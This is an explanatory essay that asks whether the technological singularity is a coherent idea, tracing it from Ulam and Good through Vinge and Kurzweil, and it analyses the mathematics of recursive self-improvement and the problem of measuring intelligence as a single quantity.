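# Is the technological singularity a coherent prospect? Limits to self-improvement and the reach of human concepts

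## What is the singularity supposed to be, and what would make the idea incoherent?

The technological singularity (or "the singularity") is the prospect that AI systems will improve themselves faster and faster until they far exceed human ability and move beyond human understanding. The idea dates from the middle of the twentieth century, and for decades it was discussed mainly by mathematicians, futurists and science-fiction writers. Leaders of AI companies now say it is under way. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced that the world was now in the singularity, and in October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun that year.

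Altman also described the transition as part of one exponential curve, with no single tipping point. By some older definitions, a transition like that would not be a singularity. The word has gained several meanings since the 1950s, and the idea may be coherent in one sense but muddled in another, so its history matters here.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" comes from an obituary, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), in which Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend and fellow mathematician about how fast technology and ways of life were changing. The acceleration seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where a function breaks down, as 1/x does at x = 0. Ulam did not record which of the two men chose the word. The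 remark concerns technology and human life in general and does not mention intelligent machines. It directly follows a different worry of von Neumann's, that humanity's curiosity about science might one day cease.

The British mathematician I. J. Good brought machines into the discussion with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He began by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, then presented a theory of how the brain works, since he thought the designers would need to understand it better. In the paper's most quoted passage, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence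 explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one by the end of the twentieth century.

Good defines his starting machine as one that already far surpasses every human, so he assumes vastly superhuman ability instead of deriving it, and leaves open how anyone gets that far. His conclusion also doesn't follow from his premises. If each machine designs a better one, ability keeps rising, but it could rise forever without getting much higher, just as the sequence 1, 1½, 1¾, 1⅞ and so on never passes 2. An explosion needs further premises about how large the steps are and how long each one takes, which the philosopher David Chalmers later tried to supply.

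Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, made the word famous. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called its arrival a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He described four possible routes to it. People might build superhumanly intelligent computers, large computer networks might "wake up", people might work so closely with their computers that the two together counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain. Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential to the singularity, however it came about. He noted that von Neumann seemed to have had "normal progress" in mind, which Vinge thought would bring only a glut of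 technical riches that nobody properly absorbs.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil then popularized the idea, and changed it again, in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). His "law of accelerating returns" holds that each advance in technology supplies tools for the next, so progress as a whole grows exponentially. He put the singularity at 2045. He expects growth rates to become enormous but remain finite. In his view, growth will continue without a break, and history will only appear to break at that date because people's ability to understand what is happening is limited.

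Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools, which he named Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, pairs them with Kurzweil, Vinge and Good respectively. The schools are hard to reconcile. The strong version of Accelerating Change holds that technological change follows smooth curves, from which forecasters can predict much of the future. On Vinge's view, forecasters lose that ability at the singularity.

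### Growth, height and opacity

The schools are a rough guide, because most writers on the subject belong to more than one. It is clearer to separate their claims.

The *growth claim* is that self-improvement makes AI ability grow at a rising rate for a sustained period. The mechanism is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. Humans may still do most of the work. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), counts an AI system that produces or selects training data for its successor as RSI, and describes this as plausibly happening already. In current usage, an intelligence explosion is a period in which RSI makes AI ability grow at a rising rate.

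Such growth is usually compared with exponential growth, in which a quantity grows by the same percentage over equal periods of time. Something that doubles every two years is 32 times as large after ten years and about a thousand times as large after twenty. The yearly additions grow while the percentage stays the same, so an exponential curve has no moment of take-off. From any point on the curve, the past looks flat and the future steep. An intelligence explosion in the strict sense requires the percentage itself to keep rising. Growth of any kind may also flatten out, and the level at which it does so is called the plateau.

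The *height claim* is that the growth, wherever it levels off, ends in superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Either claim could be true without the other. AI ability could rise rapidly for several years and stop a little above the best human experts, which would make the growth claim true and the height claim false. Or human researchers could slowly raise it to superintelligence over two centuries, without an explosion.

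A further claim is the *opacity claim*, that the result lies beyond human prediction or beyond human concepts. Something can be unpredictable without being beyond human concepts. Nobody can predict next week's lottery numbers, for example, but everyone knows what kind of thing they will be. People could neither predict nor describe what a being beyond human concepts does. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), in an email discussion that Vinge joined, considered the popular idea that our superhuman successors would be to people roughly what people are to insects. If that comparison is accurate, any attempt to understand such a being is hopeless. Good had made a weaker claim. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later machines, and that he was in no position to guess what principles they would devise. A system no cleverer than a person might also be opaque, if it classified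 things in a way that no person could follow.

### Incoherent, or only unlikely?

The singularity is a coherent prospect if the term describes a possible state of affairs, however unlikely. A fair coin landing heads ten thousand times in a row is extremely improbable but still coherent. Estimating a probability makes sense only for coherent prospects, which excludes something like a round square.

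The idea of a singularity would most plainly be incoherent if it contained a contradiction. A finite machine with infinite ability would be one. Another would be a machine that can do absolutely everything, which raises the old puzzle of whether it could make a stone too heavy for itself to lift. Current definitions avoid both. Genewein and colleagues observe that people now use "singularity" for rapid take-offs in which nothing becomes infinite, and they insist that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

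Genewein and colleagues acknowledge a subtler potential contradiction in their own definition. If superintelligence means outperforming humans, and humans may use any tool they can invent, then no system could ever qualify, because humans could build the superintelligence first and use it to match its performance. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the human side of the comparison. Their superintelligence must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. This resolves the contradiction, but it also shows that "superhuman" means little unless the definition specifies which humans and what equipment they have.

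An idea can be free of contradiction and still fail because its central quantity is undefined. A day at 20 °C is not twice as hot as a day at 10 °C, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the point where water freezes, and "twice as hot" has a fixed meaning only on a scale with a true zero. Claims that a machine is twice as intelligent as a person, or that intelligence doubles every year, may have the same problem. Every growth curve in this literature plots some quantity, and if that quantity is undefined, the growth claim is neither true nor false. This would be less of a problem for the height claim, because one can say that a system beats people at every task on a long list without saying by how many units.

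The last kind of failure is harder to spot. Someone who says "it is raining, but I don't believe it" describes a situation that could be real, but they can't coherently assert both halves at once. The opacity claim invites a similar problem, because its defenders tend to call a being indescribable and then describe it. Vinge held that our models must be discarded, yet later in the same essay he said the new minds would communicate at widely varying bandwidths, copy and merge pieces of ego, and enlarge or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem in hand. He could be in a position to tell readers this only if some human models still hold. The obvious solution is to specify which concepts fail and which still apply, which makes the opacity claim defensible but much less dramatic.

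Most of the familiar objections to the singularity dispute whether it will happen, not whether the idea is coherent. Chips or electricity may run short. Research may get harder as the easy discoveries run out. Growth in nature tends to follow an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. If these objections succeed, the growth claim is false, and a claim has to be coherent to be false. Vinge himself described how the singularity might fail to happen. Engineers would be unable to automate the complexity of the design work, so hardware performance would level off, and people would have some very powerful machines that never "wake up". He thought this would probably look like a golden age, and would also be an end of progress.

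Some philosophical critics argue that the singularity is among the most obscure concepts in AI, perhaps on a par with mind or soul in the philosophy of mind, and that attempts to define it rely on equally obscure terms. They object to every reading of the concept. If it means literally that some quantity goes to infinity, it is an artefact of the equations and will probably never occur in nature. If it means, more loosely, an upheaval caused by exponential progress, it goes beyond the data, which fit an S-curve equally well. If it means neither, they consider it nonsense and think researchers should drop it.

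This trilemma conflates different kinds of failure. The critics fault the loose reading for lacking evidence, but a claim can lack evidence and still be meaningful. A nonsensical claim would be truly incoherent, but the critics reach that verdict largely by elimination, after faulting the other two readings on other grounds. Their serious objection is about definitions. It is strong against "the singularity" as a single undivided notion, but much weaker against a statement such as "RSI will carry AI ability far above that of the best humans", provided that someone can say what ability is.

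That leaves two questions, one about growth and one about description. The first is how AI ability would grow through self-improvement, whether it would level off, and how far above the human level. The second is whether words such as "intelligence", "goal" and "belief" would still fit the resulting system, and whether death, scarcity, bodily need and the other conditions of human life would mean anything to it. The second question is much less interesting if growth levels off near human ability. If growth goes very far, the answer to the second question limits what we can say about the first, because "far above human ability" is itself a description in human words, and a being to which no human concept applied could not be above anyone. Anyone who claims that AI will far surpass humans therefore has to accept that some human concepts would still apply to it.

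## What shapes can self-improving growth take, and when does it level off?

Good's argument left open how much each new machine improves on the last, and how long it takes to build. Mathematical models of an intelligence explosion fill that gap with an assumption. Most of the recent ones, which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) reviews in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, assume that the speed at which AI ability improves depends on how much ability there already is. If A stands for AI ability and t for time, economists usually write this as

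dA/dt = kA^r

The left-hand side is the speed of improvement. The constant k only sets the unit of time, so the exponent r determines the kind of growth. When r is 1, a system with twice the ability improves twice as fast. It improves less than twice as fast when r is below 1, and more than twice as fast when r is above 1. The value of r in real research depends on whether each discovery makes the next one easier or harder. It is also unclear whether a single number can represent ability at all. We can work out which shapes of growth are possible without settling either question.

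Suppose that A = 1 at the start and k = 1. If r = ½, ability after time t is (1 + t/2)², which is 36 at t = 10. If r = 1, ability grows exponentially as e^t and reaches 22,026 at t = 10. If r = 2, ability is 1/(1 − t), a hyperbola that reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and becomes infinite at t = 1. A definite time at which a quantity in a model becomes infinite is called a finite-time singularity.

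The doubling times explain the difference. With r = ½, each doubling takes longer than the last (0.83 units of time, then 1.17, then 1.66). With r = 1, every doubling takes 0.69 units. With r = 2, the doublings take ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which add up to 1, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time.

The exponent doesn't have to be near 2 for this to happen. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) solved the equation for exponents closer and closer to 1, and found that growth still reaches infinity but takes longer, getting there at t = 10 when r = 1.1 and at t = 100 when r = 1.01. In this family of equations, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite time.

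### How little the early data show

None of these curves levels off. For a curve to level off, something has to slow growth as ability rises, and the standard way to model this is to subtract a term that starts out tiny. For ability A with a ceiling of 1,000, the logistic equation is dA/dt = A − A²/1000. The subtracted term cancels a thousandth of the growth at A = 1, half at A = 500, and all of it at A = 1,000.

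Adding the same small term has the opposite effect. The equation dA/dt = A + A²/1000 is a rescaled version of the one Moravec (1999) thought the most realistic of his first attempts in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. In his model, humans add to the world's knowledge at a steady pace, while computers get faster as knowledge grows and gradually overtake them. This curve has a finite-time singularity at t = 6.9. All three curves below start at 1.

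| Time | With a ceiling of 1,000 | Pure exponential | With a finite-time singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.71 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 20.1 | 20.5 |
| 5 | 129 | 148 | 174 |
| 6 | 288 | 403 | 675 |
| 10 | 957 | 22,026 | infinite since t = 6.9 |

At t = 3, when ability has grown about twentyfold, the two outer curves each differ from the exponential by about 2 per cent. Any realistic measurement error would hide that gap, even though one curve is about to flatten and the other is about to blow up. A higher ceiling would be even harder to detect. With a ceiling of 1,000,000, the logistic would match the exponential to four figures at t = 3. It would reach its halfway point at t = 13.8 instead of t = 6.9, so raising the ceiling a thousandfold only doubles the time to the halfway point.

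Sandberg (2009) recounts in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that Theodore Modis collected turning points in the history of evolution and found that a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, fitted them best, with the present about halfway along. Kurzweil replotted the same data but concluded that the rate of such shifts was doubling every decade.

A similar disagreement now surrounds a measure called the time horizon. The research organisation METR estimates the length of the tasks, in human working time, that an AI system can complete half the time, and these estimates have risen roughly exponentially. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) compares them with a model in which several components of AI progress, such as base models and reasoning, each follow an S-curve and multiply together. The product grows exponentially at first and flattens once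 the last component levels off, unless new breakthroughs arrive. The model's fit to the data so far is weak evidence for a plateau, just as a good exponential fit would be weak evidence against one. METR also can't track the trend much further with its current tasks because, as Ord notes, the longest take only 16 hours of human work.

### Why modellers don't believe in the infinity

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population figures. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recounts this fit and notes that the population was still finite a month before that date.

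The fit was more reasonable than the date suggests. A larger population contains more inventors, and their inventions can support a larger population. The economist Michael Kremer later found that, over the very long run, the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, which is the r = 2 case. Several authors judged the hyperbola a good description of the historical record. Sandberg reports that the actual population departed from the curve starting around 1970.

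Modellers generally take the infinity in such an equation to mean that the model has stopped applying. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both give infinite quantities at some points, where they reach their limits, but they remain useful elsewhere. Ord isn't sure that anyone who works on intelligence explosions believes AI ability will become infinite, and Sandberg, who listed nine meanings of "technological singularity", noted that few if any people find infinite progress plausible.

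The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published the first such model of AI in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He imagined machines with roughly the problem-solving capacity of a human computer scientist and described their effect on research with two equations. In one, the research community of humans and machines grows at a rate equal to spending on AI multiplied by the computing power that a dollar buys. In the other, the percentage rate at which computing power per dollar improves is proportional to the size of the community. Computing power per dollar was then doubling about every four years, so a community twice as large would double it in two. His timeline starts when ten thousand of these machines, about the size he assumed for the whole field of computer science, would cost $100 million. If people spent $10 million a year on them, the community would become infinite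 after about eleven years. With ten times the spending, this would take less than five years, and with a tenth, a little over twenty-one.

Solomonoff told readers not to take the infinity literally, because infinities in science usually show that the equations break down near that point. He thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially, which until then had required a succession of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He conceded that "infinity is a bit high" and settled on at least hundredfold growth over the eleven years.

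Sandberg describes work on economic growth that rejects any equation in which knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. The same work rejects exponents below 1, because those curves imply that knowledge was zero at a definite past date, as (1 + t/2)² is at t = −2. Only r = 1 avoids both problems, so on this view growth has to be exactly exponential. Sandberg replies that there is no good reason to demand that a highly simplified model hold for all of time, and this seems right. On the hyperbola 1/(1 − t), ability rises from 10 to 1,000 between t = 0.9 and t = 0.999. A model that was accurate only over that stretch would still have correctly predicted a hundredfold rise.

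### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Kurzweil wanted a model in which growth was faster than exponential but stayed finite. In a 2003 discussion with Vinge and Moravec, which Ord quotes, he said it was hard to see how to get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". He preferred the equation dA/dt = A log A. A number's logarithm is roughly proportional to its number of digits, so this equation is only slightly faster than the one for exponential growth.

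His argument for it came from networks. If the number of people on the internet doubles, its value to each of them rises only a little, perhaps in proportion to the logarithm of the number of users. Multiplying the value per user by the number of users, A, gives A log A. Ord reached the same formula independently by thinking about researchers. If A is the number of AI researchers and each benefits slightly from the work of all the others, the contribution of each might grow as log A, and the total as A log A.

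The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a system that started at A = 1 would never improve. If it starts at 2.72, ability is e^(e^t), a double exponential. Its values at t = 1, 2 and 3 are about 15, 1,600 and 530 million. The percentage growth rate rises without limit, so the curve is super-exponential and eventually overtakes every exponential, but ability is still finite at every date.

Ord gives a general test for whether such a curve ever reaches infinity, based on how long the climb takes. If f(A) is the speed of improvement at ability A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), and the whole climb takes the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level upwards. The curve reaches infinity at that time if the integral is finite, and never does if the integral grows without limit. For f(A) = A², starting from 1, the integral is 1, which is why the hyperbola above became infinite at t = 1. For f(A)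 = A, the time to reach a given height is the logarithm of that height, which grows without limit. For f(A) = A log A, it is the logarithm of the logarithm, which also grows without limit, but so slowly that a system starting at 2.72 would pass 10^100 at t = 5.4.

The test also requires f(A) to stay above zero at every level along the way. If it falls to zero at some level, improvement stops there, even if the equation implies explosive growth at higher and lower levels.

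A small change to the equation can determine whether growth reaches infinity in finite time. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm is enough to bring the infinity back. A rate of A log A log(log A) gives a triple exponential, but raising the last factor to any power above 1 produces a finite-time singularity. The curves between exponential growth and a finite-time singularity therefore occupy a narrow range, and Ord admits that a mild tendency for discoveries to get harder could easily push growth out of it. He thinks that if improvement really were continuous, this range would be little more than a curiosity.

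Kurzweil's reason for rejecting infinity also doesn't favor A log A. A finite world can't hold 10^100 units of knowledge either, and A log A passes that figure soon after t = 5. Even a plain exponential eventually outgrows any finite world. If finiteness counts against A², it counts against every curve that never flattens, and so supports a plateau. The value of the internet to its users also may not be a good guide to the productivity of research. Sandberg found a further gap in Kurzweil's earlier derivation of double-exponential growth, which assumes that the resources for computing grow at a steady rate regardless of how much knowledge there is. If more knowledge also produced more resources, the infinity would return.

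### Improvement comes in rounds

Every equation so far treats improvement as continuous, as though an AI system used each gain the instant it appeared. In practice, a new model has to finish training before it can help build its successor, and a better chip design has to be manufactured before it can be used. Ord compares this to the howl of a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps of that length, which are short enough that people hear a smooth rise. In AI research the steps can last months or years. Ord calls the length of a step the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

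If improvement comes in rounds of fixed length, ability can grow very quickly but remains finite after any number of rounds. Suppose each round adds A² to ability A. Starting from 1, ability after successive rounds is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If ability instead grows continuously at a rate of A², also starting from 1, it becomes infinite at t = 1. If each round lasts one unit of time, the round-by-round version has only reached 2 by then.

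This is because only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Even if each round added e^A, ability would grow faster than any of the double or triple exponentials above but would still be finite at every date. The same holds when rounds get shorter but never drop below some minimum length. Li and colleagues, who build on Ord's work, find the same in their own models, where any fixed delay between an improvement and its effect on research prevents growth from reaching infinity in finite time. In the version without randomness, growth ends up doubly exponential.

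A finite-time singularity therefore requires rounds that keep getting shorter. Ord proves that ability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total while the gains add up to an infinite one. The first condition allows infinitely many rounds to fit in before the date, and the second ensures that ability passes every finite level. Ord calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about fitting infinitely many steps into a finite journey.

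He illustrates this with a simplified version of Solomonoff's model. Suppose AI systems do all the work of designing faster computers, and the first doubling of computer speed takes 2 years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1 year, the one after that half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings therefore take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Exceeding one requirement can't make up for failing the other. Suppose the nth round of a process lasts 1/n years and multiplies ability, A, by 2^A. The gains are enormous, but 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit, so ability never becomes infinite in a finite time. If the nth round instead lasts 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to ability, the rounds are only slightly shorter and the gains shrink towards zero, but ability becomes infinite after about a century.

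This makes the doubling time, which forecasters often use, a poor guide to whether growth will become infinite in a finite time. In the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, the doubling time falls towards zero because each round multiplies ability by more than the last, but the rounds stay the same length. Doubling time depends on both how long a round takes and how much it increases ability, while only the length of the rounds determines whether infinitely many can fit into a finite time. When improvement happens in rounds, Ord considers super-exponential growth that never becomes infinite to be the default.

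### The acceleration can end long before the growth does

In the real world, AI could shorten each round of self-improvement a great deal, but not to nothing. Ord points out that feedback loops in AI research vary widely in length. Inventing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades. Improving pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, takes months. Rewriting a model's scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work through a task, may take seconds. But the quick loops affect only a small part of what makes a system good at research. A fixed model that kept redesigning its own scaffold would probably soon run out of useful changes.

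To see the effect of such a floor, suppose that each round raises ability by 20 per cent, that the first round takes 12 months, and that each later round is 10 per cent shorter than the one before. If the rounds can keep shortening forever, they add up to ten years, at which point ability is infinite. Now suppose that no round can take less than a month. The rounds reach that length after a little over nine years, when ability is about 80 times its starting level. After that, ability grows by a steady 20 per cent a month, or nearly ninefold a year. At ten years, it is about 410 times its starting level rather than infinite.

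At that point the intelligence explosion in the strict sense is over, because the percentage growth rate has stopped rising. This would happen even without a ceiling on ability. If there were a ceiling at a million times the starting level, ability would keep growing exponentially for about four more years before coming close to it.

Ord thinks a real intelligence explosion might go through four phases. First, human researchers drive progress, and ability grows exponentially at human speed. Then RSI shortens the rounds, so the growth rate rises and growth is super-exponential for a while. As the generation time nears its floor, growth becomes exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, ability approaches its ceiling, wherever that lies, and levels off, so the machine-speed exponential is the lower part of a logistic curve.

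The order of these phases assumes that the ceiling is high enough and that each round improves ability by the same percentage. If the ceiling were only 50 times the starting level in the example, ability would level off while the rounds were still getting shorter, and there would be no machine-speed exponential. Ord calls the constant percentage plausible but doesn't derive it. If the percentage rose with ability, as in the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, growth would keep accelerating even with rounds of constant length, and only some other limit would stop it. If each round added the same amount, the curve would eventually become a straight line.

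There is a loose historical precedent for growth jumping from one steady rate to a much faster one. According to Sandberg's summary, the economist Robin Hanson found that three exponential phases, roughly those of hunting, farming and industry, fitted estimates of world economic output over the past two million years well, and better than a hyperbola did. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the first phase, every 909 years in the second and every 6.3 years in the third. Each shift was quick compared with the pace of the phase before it. Estimates of Stone Age output are rough, so this is suggestive at best, but the same broad history that von Foerster read as a run towards infinity can also be read as a few long exponentials with short bursts of acceleration between them.

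A growth rate that stops rising may still be far too fast for people to keep up with. Ord gives the case in which RSI makes progress ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve. Each year would then bring as much progress as humans alone would have made in a decade. This would not be an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, but he thinks it would carry many of the same dangers.

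### What measurements could settle

Suppose that someone measures AI ability every month and finds that it grew by 10 per cent, then 20 per cent, then 30 per cent. If ability follows the equation dA/dt = kA^r, a rising growth rate means that r is above 1 and that ability becomes infinite at a finite time. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, ability would follow the curve e^(0.05t²), which is super-exponential but never becomes infinite. Ord uses this example to warn against reading too much into local measurements. Without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, data from a finite period can neither confirm that an explosion is under way nor rule one out. Whether the integral or the sum of generation times is finite depends on the whole curve, including its future part, and growth can speed up after a slow start or slow down after a fast one.

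He thinks measurement can still help. Economists can estimate the elasticity of improvement (r in the simple equation), which is the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when ability rises by 1 per cent. He thinks an elasticity above 1 over some range is some evidence for an explosion, and an elasticity below 1 is some evidence against one. He would also want to know whether the elasticity is changing and how far the generation time can fall. He suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

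The speed of AI progress is an unreliable sign of whether self-improvement sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a feedback loop with a delay, in which each advance also makes further advances harder. The loop sustains itself when the feedback outweighs that difficulty. A faster baseline pace of research strengthens both effects alike, so progress can be rapid without a self-sustaining loop or slow with one.

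Small errors in the exponent matter a great deal near the borderline. In Moravec's solutions, halving the amount by which the exponent r exceeds 1 doubles the wait for infinity. Growth reaches infinity at t = 100 with an exponent of 1.01 and at t = 1,000 with 1.001, but never with an exponent of exactly 1. Li and colleagues conclude from this that if the evidence can't exclude exponents just above the critical value, the average waiting time is infinite, even though the model is certain to reach infinity whenever the exponent is above that value.

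Li and colleagues also ask how soon anyone could tell that improvements were arriving at an accelerating rate rather than a steady one. Their imaginary observer has every advantage, seeing each improvement and its exact date and knowing in advance both the starting rate and the precise acceleration to look for. With the growth exponent they use for illustration, improvements of 10 per cent each and a 5 per cent chance of error, the observer would need about 29 improvements to tell, by their formula. By then ability would have risen more than fifteenfold. Even an observer who knew that ability would become infinite could not predict the date precisely, because chance delays keep the uncertainty in the remaining time at a constant proportion of its length.

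Real observers have much less information. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to turn hyperbolic growth into an S-curve that levels off far below infinity, but say nobody knows at what point this will happen to automated AI research. The available records are model releases, experiments and benchmark scores, which someone still has to convert into values of A.

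## Is intelligence one quantity that could grow without limit?

Plotting AI progress as a growth curve requires ranking AI systems by intelligence and then giving each rank a number. Growth rates, doublings and plateaus all depend on those numbers, because a ranking doesn't show how far apart the systems are. Similarly, you can tell who beat whom from a marathon's finishing order, but you need the times to know by how much. Ord thinks that nobody has solved either problem for intelligence, and that assigning the numbers gets much less attention than ranking the systems.

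### Ranking by skill, or by speed of learning

The simplest way to rank AI systems is by their scores on a list of tasks. Suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in writing, while another scores 60 and 80. If both tasks count equally, the second leads by 70 to 65. If mathematics counts for 70 per cent, the first leads by 75 to 66. The scores don't determine which weights are right. A third system that scores 95 and 85 outranks both on any weights, so a series of AI systems has a clear order as long as each one beats its predecessor at everything on the list.

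Among people the weights matter less, because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists call the common factor g, for "general intelligence". But they found it by testing people, and machines need not show the same pattern. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning. But a machine that plays it well may be good at nothing else. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but neither the program nor the knowledge of how to build it carried over to anything beyond similar board games.

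Chollet, then a researcher at Google, therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills it wasn't prepared for, given its built-in knowledge and its experience. He objects to measuring skill alone because developers can raise it by adding training data. With unlimited data, even a lookup table that finds the most similar stored situation could master any video game. OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

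One mind can be more skilled than another but slower to learn. The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child adapts faster but can do much less. An AI system could likewise become more skilled every year without becoming more intelligent in Chollet's sense, if its developers kept supplying more data. Recursive self-improvement probably needs both skill and fast learning, because a system that helps with AI research has to know the existing methods and cope with problems that nobody has solved before.

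Chollet's definition has critics too. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we intuitively mean by the word. Chollet also devised ARC, a test made of puzzles that people find easy but that are hard to solve from memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. AI systems have nearly mastered the first version, on which the ARC Prize Foundation has verified a score of 98 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. We can't tell from the score alone whether the system learns efficiently or owes its skill to the amount of training data Google used. Chollet had the same complaint about other tests.

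### A measure with a built-in maximum

The No Free Lunch theorem, which Chollet cites, shows that all problem-solving methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. A test of intelligence therefore can't avoid choosing tasks by including all of them with equal weight. Ranking the methods requires unequal weights, and Legg and Hutter give simpler problems more weight.

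They define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which can be any game, puzzle or world that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The environment's weight, 2^−K, halves with each extra bit, so it is about a thousandth for a 10-bit description and about a millionth for a 20-bit one. The agent's score, Υ, is the sum of its weighted expected rewards over all environments.

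Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it does well only at chess. A crude agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it makes a little progress in a great many environments. A theoretical agent called AIXI scores highest. It considers every environment that fits its observations and always picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, or even calculate an agent's exact score.

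On Legg and Hutter's definition, intelligence can't grow without limit, because neither the rewards nor the weights can add up to more than 1. This limit comes from the way they built the measure, much as no student can score more than 100 per cent in an exam. It doesn't show how far above human beings a system could score.

The ranking also depends on the choice of programming language, or more exactly of reference machine, because that choice determines the length of each program. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a suitable choice of machine can bring any computable agent's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI itself can score near the minimum if it is scored with a different machine from the one used to define it. Their construction gives a high weight to a world where any departure from one fixed course of behaviour leads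 to zero reward forever. Such machines are contrived, but Leike and Hutter saw no answer in sight to the question of which machine is natural.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises the further problem that an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in the few environments that can be described in 100 bits or fewer, even though almost all environments take more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to simplicity altogether.

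Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. However bad an agent is, its mistakes are the right moves in some possible environment. So no AI system could surpass people at every conceivable task. It could still surpass them at everything on a long list of tasks that people care about, which is enough for the height claim, because that claim concerns nearly all intellectual work, not every imaginable environment.

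### The same progress on different scales

Agreeing on how to rank systems by intelligence doesn't settle what numbers to assign them. Ord gives the example of Elo ratings, which measure how well chess players and programs play. An Elo rating is a logarithmic measure of a more basic quantity, playing strength. Ignoring draws, the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other, and on the usual scale a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If a program gains 100 points every year, its rating grows linearly while its playing strength grows exponentially.

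| Years | Elo points gained | Playing strength | Win rate against its original version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

The program's progress is linear when measured in Elo points, exponential in playing strength, and nearly flat by the end in win rate. The win rate flattens because of a limit in the test, while the program keeps improving as fast as before. People who agree about the result of every game may therefore still disagree about whether the progress is slow and steady or explosive, because they are using different measures.

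A change of scale can even produce an infinity. Ord considers a system whose reliability improves, where A is the average number of tasks it attempts per failure, so its success rate is 1 − 1/A. If it fails once in ten tasks, A is 10 and the success rate is 90 per cent. Now suppose A grows as 1/(1 − t), the hyperbola with a finite-time singularity at t = 1. The success rate is then 1 − (1 − t) = t.

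| Time | Tasks per failure | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 | infinite | 100% |

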